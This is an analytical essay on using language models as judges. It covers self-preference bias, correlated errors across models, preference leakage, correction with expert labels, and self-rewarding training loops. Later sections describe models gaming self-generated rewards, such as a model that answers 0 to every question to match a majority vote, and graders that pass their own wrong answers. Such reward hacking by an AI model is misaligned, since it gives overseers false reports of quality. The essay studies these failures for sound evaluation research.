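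Hiding who wrote an answer cannot correct a judge's mistaken belief. If a judge wrongly concludes that the village chief in a story is lying, it will mark the right answer as wrong, whatever name is attached to the answer and whatever style it is written in. Mahbub and Feng argue that eliminating self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. They think researchers should instead try to stop judges from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

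### Hiding the author

If the bias comes from a label, the easiest remedy is to remove the label. Another option is to tell the judge to ignore it, but this works only if the judge complies, and none of the experiments above measured whether it would. In a blind test such an instruction can do little, because there is no label to ignore and the judge may not detect the influence of familiar wording or a shared mistake.

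Rewording a judge's answer is meant to stop the judge from recognising it. In Mahbub and Feng's main test, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then rejected their own wrong answers more often. When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Kimi K2 chose the rival's 32.2% of the time, up from 28.8%, and Mistral Small did so 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. These gains are useful for such a small change, but both judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

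The synonyms did not noticeably make the answers worse. Human raters found the two versions equally good in a check of 500 examples, and the change had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer. However, Mistral Small's accuracy at recognising its own answers fell by only 1.2 points, from a very low 8.3%. Synonyms also make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so they may work by making the answer less familiar rather than harder to recognise.

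Rewording can reduce the measured bias and still make the judge less accurate. Suppose the judge's own answer is right in 80 of 100 pairs and wrong in the other 20. The judge picks its own answer in 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20, so it gives 76 + 6 = 82 correct verdicts. After rewording, it picks its own answer in 72 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. The share of its own wrong answers that it picks falls from 70% to 60%, but the number of correct verdicts also falls, from 82 to 72 + 8 = 80.

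Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges in the study, most for Llama 3.1 8B (5.4%). It fell for the other three, by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, 1.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.3% for Mistral Small. Mahbub and Feng report a more extreme case from earlier work, in which researchers altered a judge's internal activations to suppress self-preference. This reversed about half of the verdicts in which the judge had correctly preferred its own answer.

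Rewording also requires an extra call to another model and changes the text being evaluated. The change is harmless when the judge only checks whether an answer about a story is right, but not when it grades the writing or checks for an exact phrase. For code, Mahbub and Feng changed the style and confirmed that each program still gave the same output. Llama 3.3 70B then became better at rejecting its own faulty code against five of six rivals. Llama 3.1 70B improved against three and stayed the same against the rest.

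### Changing how the judge grades

Other remedies change the judge's task rather than the answers. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving a single overall verdict. The idea comes from research on people, who rely more on intuition when they have too much to consider at once. The method needs only a new prompt, though the judge must give more verdicts. It reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, which would bring a bias of 20 points down to about 14.

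That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because Yang and colleagues measure bias on pairs of equally good answers, where neither choice is wrong. Breaking up the task may not reduce bias in other formats. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list. Format mattered more in their tests with simple instructions, where judges favoured their own answers much more when comparing two answers directly than when grading each one separately. Evaluators who don't need direct comparisons can therefore avoid some of the bias by having judges grade answers separately.

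Longer reasoning before the verdict improved accuracy but did not clearly reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same instructions. From low to high effort, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 90% to 92%, with no clear change in its bias. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at low effort, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. The margins of error are wide, so the increase in bias may not be real.

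Longer reasoning could make a judge more accurate overall and also more biased towards its own answers. At the default setting, Sonnet wrongly passed 36% of its own failures and 37% of those from unrelated models. Suppose longer reasoning reduced these rates to 16% and 10%. Sonnet would make far fewer mistakes, but its own outputs would have a six-point advantage. A developer who wants to find faults in individual answers should choose the longer reasoning and pay for the extra computing. Someone ranking Sonnet against its competitors might prefer the default setting, which would be less accurate but also less biased.

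Reference answers are the most direct remedy for shared ignorance. If a judge would answer 12 to a problem and the answer key gives 15, it only has to compare each solution with the key. However, the references that sharply reduced GPT-4's errors in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test were GPT-4's own solutions. References that a judge writes itself help only if it can solve the problem, since otherwise they repeat its mistake.

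Somebody else therefore has to write and check the reference, which removes much of the saving from using a judge model. Errors in the reference also become errors in the grades, and the audit of FrontierMath showed that such errors can be common even when experts write the problems. For essays and advice, a reference is only one of many good answers, so a judge that follows it closely may penalise a better one. A list of criteria allows more variety but leaves more to the judge's discretion, and GPT-5 still overrated its own replies when grading with one on HealthBench.

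## Is a different model an independent grader?

An evaluator who worries that GPT-5 overrates its own medical replies can have another company's model grade them. This removes GPT-5's preference for its own answers, but the new judge may make many of the same mistakes. Developers train language models on much of the same web text, using similar methods. Some models are built from other models or trained on their outputs. Dietz and colleagues therefore warn that keeping the grader's model family out of every system under test may not remove the bias.

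Here, two judges are independent if a mistake by one does not make the other more likely to misjudge the same answer.

### What a panel gains from independence

Suppose three judges decide by majority vote whether an answer is right, and each judge is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases and exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%. The majority is then wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single judge. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, which is no better than a single judge. If their verdicts always match on half of the answers and their mistakes are independent on the other half, the majority is wrong (20 + 10.4)/2 = 15.2% of the time.

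More judges would help only with the independent half. Even an enormous panel would still be wrong about 10% of the time.

| Judges' mistakes | Majority is wrong | Panel is unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Shared on half of the items | 15.2% | 76% | 13.7% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 100% | 20% |

In this example, the panels whose judges agree most often are the least reliable, so greater agreement may falsely reassure an evaluator.

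### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked only at questions that two models both got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. It used HELM results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the models matched about 60% of the time. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

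On the HELM data, how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong depended more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by about two percentage points. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy agree on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. Public information about a model's origins can also mislead. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

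The comparison with random picking somewhat exaggerates how similar the models are. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, even two unrelated test takers will often choose it. A mistake in the answer key also inflates the similarity, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Neither problem would easily explain why some pairs of models agree so much more than others.

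Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models more accurate than itself. In an invented example that shows why, the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer as any other model on 60% of the questions both get wrong. Model A gets 60 of the judge's 80 right and nothing else, model B gets all 80 right and ten more, and model C gets everything right. The judge marks shared wrong answers as correct and marks right answers as wrong when it missed the question, so it gives A 72 instead of 60, B 86 instead of 90, and C 80 instead of 100.

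| Model | True score | Right answers the judge shares | Wrong answers the judge shares | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The judge ranks the perfect model, C, below B because B repeats some of the judge's mistakes. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that on questions with two possible answers, such a judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order of accuracy if they all get right everything it gets right and more. Models rarely improve on a judge without missing some questions it gets right, and a judge that read C's reasoning might grade it differently. But the risk of misranking is greatest for the newest models, for which evaluators have the least other evidence.

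### Measuring similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more refined measure called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It compares how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

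A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, they would both be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they are in fact both right on 70% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 6%, they agree on 76%, and their similarity is (76 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.31. If they were still both right on 70% but never gave the same wrong answer, their similarity would be 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, would be 0.375 in both cases because it counts two wrong answers to the same question as agreement even when they differ.

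CAPA also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ, but CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers to hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct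 and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%).

Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates with skills like their own. Shared ignorance could produce the same result without any favouritism, since CAPA rises when two models make the same mistakes. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. To establish a cause, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

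They also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. On both test sets, the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Evaluators who pick the strongest judges may therefore be picking those most likely to make the same mistakes.

Choosing weaker judges for the sake of variety can make a panel less accurate. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and share every mistake, their majority verdict is also wrong 10% of the time. Three independent judges that are each wrong 20% of the time do slightly worse, at 10.4%. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated labour market where companies used language models to rank applicants. Companies hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different developer, even though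 these models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also influence models before it grades them. Developers often train a new model on synthetic data, text written by a stronger model. If the stronger model or a relative of it later acts as judge, it may reward habits that the new model learned from that text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and distinguished three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data: they may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.

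Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three large models (the teachers) then judged the small ones (the students) against one another. The preference leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge than when the other student's teacher is. If two students win equally often overall, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other's.

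The average score on two sets of user requests was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Li and colleagues then changed how the judge was related to the data.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Descendant of the judge, given the same instructions | 19.3% |
| Descendant of the judge, given different instructions | 22.3% |
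| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the "descendant" rows, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student. The judge's influence barely weakened over this extra generation, but it nearly disappeared when older models from the same families, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, did the judging. This is encouraging for evaluators who can find a distant enough judge, although an older model may be a worse judge.

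The students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a score of about zero (−0.1%). Because the score only compares the two judges with each other, this could mean either that both judged the students fairly or that they had the same tastes and favoured the same student. Human verdicts on the same answers could distinguish these explanations.

The leakage grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. The training method mattered more. When the teacher only chose which of two answers the student should prefer, instead of writing answers for it to copy, the score fell to 5.2%.

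Self-recognition does not seem to be the cause. When Li and colleagues asked the teachers to identify their own students' answers, the teachers did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. But a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain clues to their origin. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, and the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing only the distinctive wording had a smaller effect.

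The evidence from public leaderboards is thin. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on another leaderboard. Li and colleagues class these models as GPT-4's students. A difference that small among three models could have many causes.

### Evidence from 2026

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) extended the research to judges that can read images. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote captions for 4,500 pictures and scored their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's average marks, Koyama and colleagues found that all twelve favoured their own captions when given human-written captions for reference. Some models also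 favoured others in their family, perhaps because they share components and training data.

Koyama and colleagues combined several judges into a weighted panel, which reduced these preferences without reducing performance. But their measure of bias cannot detect a preference that all twelve judges share, because the adjustment treats the average mark for each writer as deserved. If every judge gave higher marks to flowery captions, for instance, a model that wrote them would appear to deserve those marks.

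Newer judges also share weaknesses. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) compared judges' verdicts on a single rule with their verdicts on a long list that contained it. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old, without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the reply against OpenAI's whole rulebook. All the judges tested became less consistent as the list grew, almost always because they became more lenient. If several judges overlook the same violation, a majority vote will overlook it too.

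A more informal test suggests that current models also share opinions. Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans* reports that a website asked twelve models for their most controversial view of humanity. In 29 of 35 answers, they said that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. This is weak evidence because it comes from one question, and sharing an opinion doesn't mean that models make the same mistakes. But people grading essays on a controversial subject would probably have more varied opinions.

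### Correcting a judge with gold labels

An evaluator can also measure a judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies. Experts grade a random sample of 200 and pass 74%, while the judge passes 79% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on the sample is five points too high, so the evaluator subtracts five points from 80% and reports 75%. This method gives the right answer on average, however biased the judge is. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the 200 expert grades, or gold labels.

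The number of gold labels the judge can save depends on the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. If the correlation is *r* and the judge has graded a very large number of answers, the best correction needs 1 − *r*² times as many gold labels as an evaluation without the judge. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the evaluation needs a quarter fewer gold labels.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can save more than half of the gold labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also fails ten right ones, so only half of its "fail" verdicts are correct. Here *r*² is 0.44, and an evaluator who would have needed 1,000 gold labels still needs about 556. If the judge instead misses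 five wrong answers and fails five right ones, *r*² is 0.20 and the evaluator needs about 800. A judge that passed every answer would also grade 90 correctly but would save no labels.

A high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge is useful. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can still overrate or underrate a model by ten points. The gap between two competing models is often much smaller than that.

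The theorem assumes that every answer either passes or fails, that the experts grade a random sample, and that the estimate must be right on average. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives scores on a continuous scale. The theorem applies to any kind of judge, including a panel that decides by majority vote. A panel can escape the limit only if its grading is more accurate than the tested model's answers. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using a judge rarely cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half, and did so only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

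Evaluators can sometimes reduce the experts' work further by asking a narrower question. Suppose a developer only wants to know whether an update has made a model worse, and the old and new versions give the same answer to 900 of 1,000 questions. Those 900 cannot affect the difference between their scores, so experts need to consider only the other 100. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) turns this idea into a statistical test, in which a judge model helps to choose which disagreements the experts check. A bad judge can waste the experts' time but cannot invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being checked. However, the method cannot measure how many of the 900 shared answers are wrong.

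### What panels, people and programs add

A panel of models costs little to run and reduces the effect of any one judge's mistakes and preferences. Dietz and colleagues recommend a majority vote that leaves out any judge related to the system under test. *EigenBench* (2025) has models judge how well others follow a written set of values, and gives more weight to the judges that themselves score well, on the premise that a model that follows the values better is also better at judging whether others do. The premise is plausible, but a group of models with similar preferences could gain weight by giving one another high scores.

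Statisticians can also estimate judges' error rates without gold labels, from patterns in the judges' agreement. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes such a method, but it assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for features such as item difficulty. Where this assumption is doubtful, the paper recommends correcting the estimates with gold labels instead. Kim and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that the errors are independent. The researchers recommend checking each pair of judge and tested model against true answers, because a judge's error rate on one model may not hold for a model more closely related to the judge.

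People's errors have different causes from models' errors, so people can catch mistakes that all the models share. Dietz and colleagues tested a search evaluator on results it had reordered itself. Its ranking of two systems differed from the human assessors' ranking in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original results.

But human graders are expensive, and their verdicts are hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions graded by experts, acknowledges that a different group of experts would produce different numbers. Adding new models also gets harder over time, because the original experts are no longer available. Human graders aren't always independent, either. Clinicians who follow the same guidelines may share those guidelines' gaps, and Dietz and colleagues warn of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people trust a model's labels without checking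 them. Having people grade before they see the model's verdict would reduce that risk.

A program that runs code and checks the output is not influenced by style and gives the same result every time. However, it can check only what somebody has specified, and the faulty tests in SWE-bench show how often specifications are wrong. Most programs also cannot grade open-ended answers.

It can also be hard to keep models out of the standard used to test a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for fixed, programmed checks alongside judge models. Yet human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code samples it used to test judges of code quality, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The judges and the systems they graded also came from a single model family. The paper acknowledges both problems and names repeating its main experiment with other families as the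 most valuable next step.

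## What happens when a model's own grades guide its training?

A biased grade misleads the people who read the score. If a developer also trains a model on its own grades, the bias can change the model itself. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model, or a close relative, grades them.
3. The developer trains the model to make highly graded answers more likely.
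4. The retrained model writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

In step 3, the developer can have the model imitate its best answers, train it on pairs of a better and a worse answer, or use reinforcement learning with the grade as the reward. The loop saves money on human graders, and it may be the only option if models come to write answers that people can't judge.

### Two early versions

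*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this kind of training, which Anthropic developed to make a chatbot less harmful. The researchers replaced human labels of harmful replies with 16 short written principles. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then told it to criticise its reply according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. They repeated this up to four times per prompt and trained a new model on the rewritten replies. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten replies were still generally less harmful.

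In the second stage, the new model wrote two replies to each prompt, and another language model picked the less harmful one according to one of the principles. These 182,831 choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness trained a preference model to predict which reply a judge would choose. Its predictions then served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

People still wrote the principles, judged helpfulness and tested the result. Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models found them less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. This test didn't rely on the model's grades, but it still reflected the designers' aim. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", so Bai and colleagues told the new ones to prefer the less evasive reply when replies were equally harmless. They suspect this instruction lowered the scores of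 the models trained on the older labels.

With too much training, the models became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law. After noticing the problem, they rewrote some of the grading principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write and grade answers. Answers can earn up to five points under the grading prompt, which is reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). The first three points are for relevance, for covering much of the question, and for answering its basic elements usefully. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more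 likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. The retrained model grades the next round of answers.

After three rounds of training on its own grades, Llama 2 70B beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also got better at grading answers. However, AlpacaEval also uses a language model to grade answers, so the ranking is weak evidence that the model's answers became more accurate. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, where a fluent answer can easily be wrong.

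### When can a model usefully grade itself?

Training on its own grades can teach a model something only if the grades contain information that the answers lacked. This can happen when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right. A model that finds such factors in one attempt out of ten, but multiplies reliably, can pick out its correct answers and learn from them.

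The grader can also get information from outside the model. For example, a model may grade its sorting program as correct, but running the program on a few lists can show that it fails.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks possible training signals by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by software tests, then judge models and other learned graders, and finally a model's own confidence or consistency. Methods using more reliable signals have shown stronger self-improvement, which the survey calls a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. The more reliable signals also cover fewer tasks, because a formal proof can't establish some things, such as whether advice is good.

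Even a reliable grade does not guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Jianzhe Lin in which a model learned to write code with real test results as the reward. Its success rate rose and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes to nearly zero. A model can also reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and a grader that checks only the answer will reinforce the reasoning too.

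### A perfect score with wrong answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When it grades its own answers, it accepts all 70 right ones and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The developer then trains it to reproduce the 90 accepted answers in the same proportions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the model's own grades | 90% | Close to 100% |
| True accuracy | 70% | About 78% (70 of 90) |

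The training helps because the grader correctly rejected ten wrong answers. But true accuracy is now 22 points below the model's own score. Further rounds of the same kind can't close the gap, because the grader accepts nearly every answer.

Reinforcement learning could push the share of right answers below 78%, because a wrong answer that the grader accepts earns the same reward as a right one. If the model can produce such wrong answers more easily than right ones, accuracy may fall while the self-graded score stays near 100%.

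The developer could detect this problem with an outside check, by comparing 200 of the trained model's answers to new questions with an answer key or having experts grade them. If about 156 are right (78%) and the model passed all 200, the 22-point gap is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the true accuracy is about six points. The answers have to come from the trained model, because training may have taught it new ways to satisfy the grader.

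Checking the grader before training would also help, if the developer looks at wrong answers separately. In the example, the grader catches only a third of the mistakes, even though it gives the correct verdict on 80 of the 100 original answers. A second model could do this check more cheaply, but it would miss the problem if it accepted the same 20 wrong answers.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

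A model can also act on its own grades without training, by reviewing an answer and rewriting it. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), which found that the models of the time mostly failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts could make their answers worse.

In an invented example, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. When it reviews its own answers, it corrects 6 of the 30 wrong ones but makes 7 of the right ones wrong, so its score falls to 69. If a program instead identifies the 30 wrong answers, the model can leave the others alone, and the same six corrections raise its score to 76.

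Later work has qualified this result more than overturned it. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, a 2026 analysis found that unaided review is more useful for explicit requirements that a model can check than for open-ended reasoning. This makes sense because it is easier to notice that a text exceeds a word limit than to find a flaw in an argument. Another 2026 study had nine models revise literary translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translations faithful to the original.

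In a 2025 experiment called the Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but it rose again after a single verification step in the third round. The paper treats this as strong support for outside checks. The decline alone is weaker evidence, since a model that had already reached a good answer would also have little left to change.

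Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often review their steps along the way. Some training methods now reward both the first solution and the revision for being right, so a model may learn from an answer key how to check its work and later do so without one. However, Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that wrong solutions contain more unproductive self-reflection than right ones of the same length. Hard questions could cause both the errors and the reflection, so this doesn't prove that reflecting does harm. The survey reports no repeat of Huang's test on the newest reasoning models, and how much they gain from unaided review is still unknown.

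### Agreement as a reward

Without an answer key, a developer can reward a model for giving the answer it gives most often. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model solves each problem several times. The most common final answer counts as correct, and the solutions that reach it receive the reward. The majority answer may change as the model changes.

The vote helps most if the attempts make independent mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard result, which also assumes that each attempt is more likely right than wrong. With 101 independent attempts, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right. If that chance falls to 40% and there are only two possible answers, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

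Training on the majority answer has a similar effect. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 questions right in 80% of its attempts and another 30 right in only 20%, because it usually gives the same wrong answer each time it tries one of them. Its accuracy is (70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2)/100 = 62%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%. Accuracy then stops rising, because the model no longer gives right answers to the other 30 questions and already earns the full reward.

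A model can also learn one habit that earns the reward on every question, which this example leaves out by assuming that training affects each question separately. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. After 846 training steps, it gave the final answer 0 both to a problem about a sugar solution and to one about a spinning wheel, even though its working contained the right answer each time (68.4 grams of sugar for the first). Because every attempt ended in 0, every attempt matched the majority and earned the full reward.

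Such failures help explain why early gains can reverse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports, citing the 2025 self-training study, that a model may improve at first, then collapse as it learns to exploit its own labels. Researchers have since tried several safeguards. One compares the model's answers across related versions of a question and adds a teacher model that changes slowly. Another detects when right answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. These methods reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on what the model already tends to answer.

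Confidence can serve as a reward in much the same way. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-training, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. In the simplest case, each round of training squares the odds between two answers, so a model that starts at 60% for one answer and 40% for the other gives the first 69% after one round and 84% after two. The model becomes much more certain without learning anything new about the question, which helps if the answer it favored is right but does harm if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that rewards tied to confidence reinforce the mistakes a model is most sure of.

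Researchers still disagree about when training without answer keys works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question unsettled, although it argues that majority-vote rewards can track rewards based on verified answers. It also cites evidence that reported gains may have other causes, such as test questions in the training data or rewards unrelated to the right answer. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes. A useful control would be to train a copy with random rewards and test both versions on questions written after the original model's training data ended.

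### When the grader changes too

A fixed grader becomes less useful as a model learns what the grader accepts, so some researchers let the grader change too. Chen and colleagues describe research agents that strengthen the rubrics for their own reports. They also describe a method that trains a model to check answers before relying on its checks. The SHARP project lets a financial trading agent revise its rubric but keeps the rubric readable, so that people can compare versions and undo a bad change.

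The most ambitious example in the survey is a system whose agents and graders develop together. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, do not retrain a language model. Their system searches for better instructions and code to put around one. In one experiment it developed both a writer of scientific papers and a reviewer:

1. For a fixed period, one reviewer grades the papers of every version of the writer.
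2. Meanwhile, new versions of the reviewer judge a separate set of papers whose real accept-or-reject decisions are known. Iacob and colleagues call this set the anchor.
3. At the end of the period, the reviewer with the best record on the anchor takes over. If there is a tie, the current reviewer stays.
4. The system deletes the old reviewer's grades, so that it never compares writers by two different standards.

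Iacob and colleagues also ran the search without replacing the reviewer. That reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers, although it matched the real decisions on the anchor only 78.2% of the time. With the full method, the reviewer's accuracy was 95.0%, with a margin of about ten points, and it accepted 90.1% of the writer's papers. Nobody knows how many of the 75 papers deserved acceptance, but half of the human-written papers in the anchor had been rejected, so a reviewer that accepts everything is not credible.

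In the main experiment, four model reviewers accepted on average 40.5% of papers by the best writer from the new method, compared with 21.8% for a writer developed with a fixed reviewer. It is hard to tell whether the papers were better, because the four reviewers accepted very different shares of the best writer's papers (5%, 31%, 40% and 86%) and no human reviewed them.

The proof-writing experiment has a similar weakness. Three model graders gave the best new proof writer an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. But one of those graders had developed alongside the new writer. Without that grader's scores, the new writer averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

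The programming results are easier to trust, because software tests decided which solutions passed. The new method solved 23 of the 28 test tasks (82.1%), while the version without a changing reviewer solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. The experiments show that a search can continue while its grader changes, but they do not yet show how much the changes improve the work.

### What fixes the direction of change?

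If the grader can change, something else has to determine what counts as a better grader. In the Red Queen system, this is mainly the anchor, which stays the same throughout the search. Iacob and colleagues prove, for example, that if the system estimates each reviewer's accuracy on the anchor to within three points, a new reviewer can be at most six points less accurate than the one it replaces. If the estimates are exact, every replacement is an improvement.

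The guarantee covers only what the anchor measures. Suppose the human reviewers whose decisions serve as the anchor undervalued papers that repeat earlier experiments. A model reviewer that came to agree with them more often would learn the same bias, and its measured accuracy would rise. The system has no procedure for checking the anchor itself.

Iacob and colleagues also changed the direction by adding a second goal. The reviewer from the fixed-grader search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones, so the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of AI-written papers and 32% of human-written ones. Its accuracy on real decisions was 80%, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-grader search.

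Iacob and colleagues say this corrects self-preference bias. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and there are no human verdicts on the AI-written ones. The method also penalises a reviewer for accepting a good paper from the AI-written group. A conference that expects many weak AI papers might tolerate this, but one that wants to judge every paper on its merits might not.

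Chen and colleagues describe a related problem, "frame lock-in", in which a training loop can be stable and have accurate grades but still optimize for a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. They argue that detecting this requires a viewpoint outside the loop's criteria.

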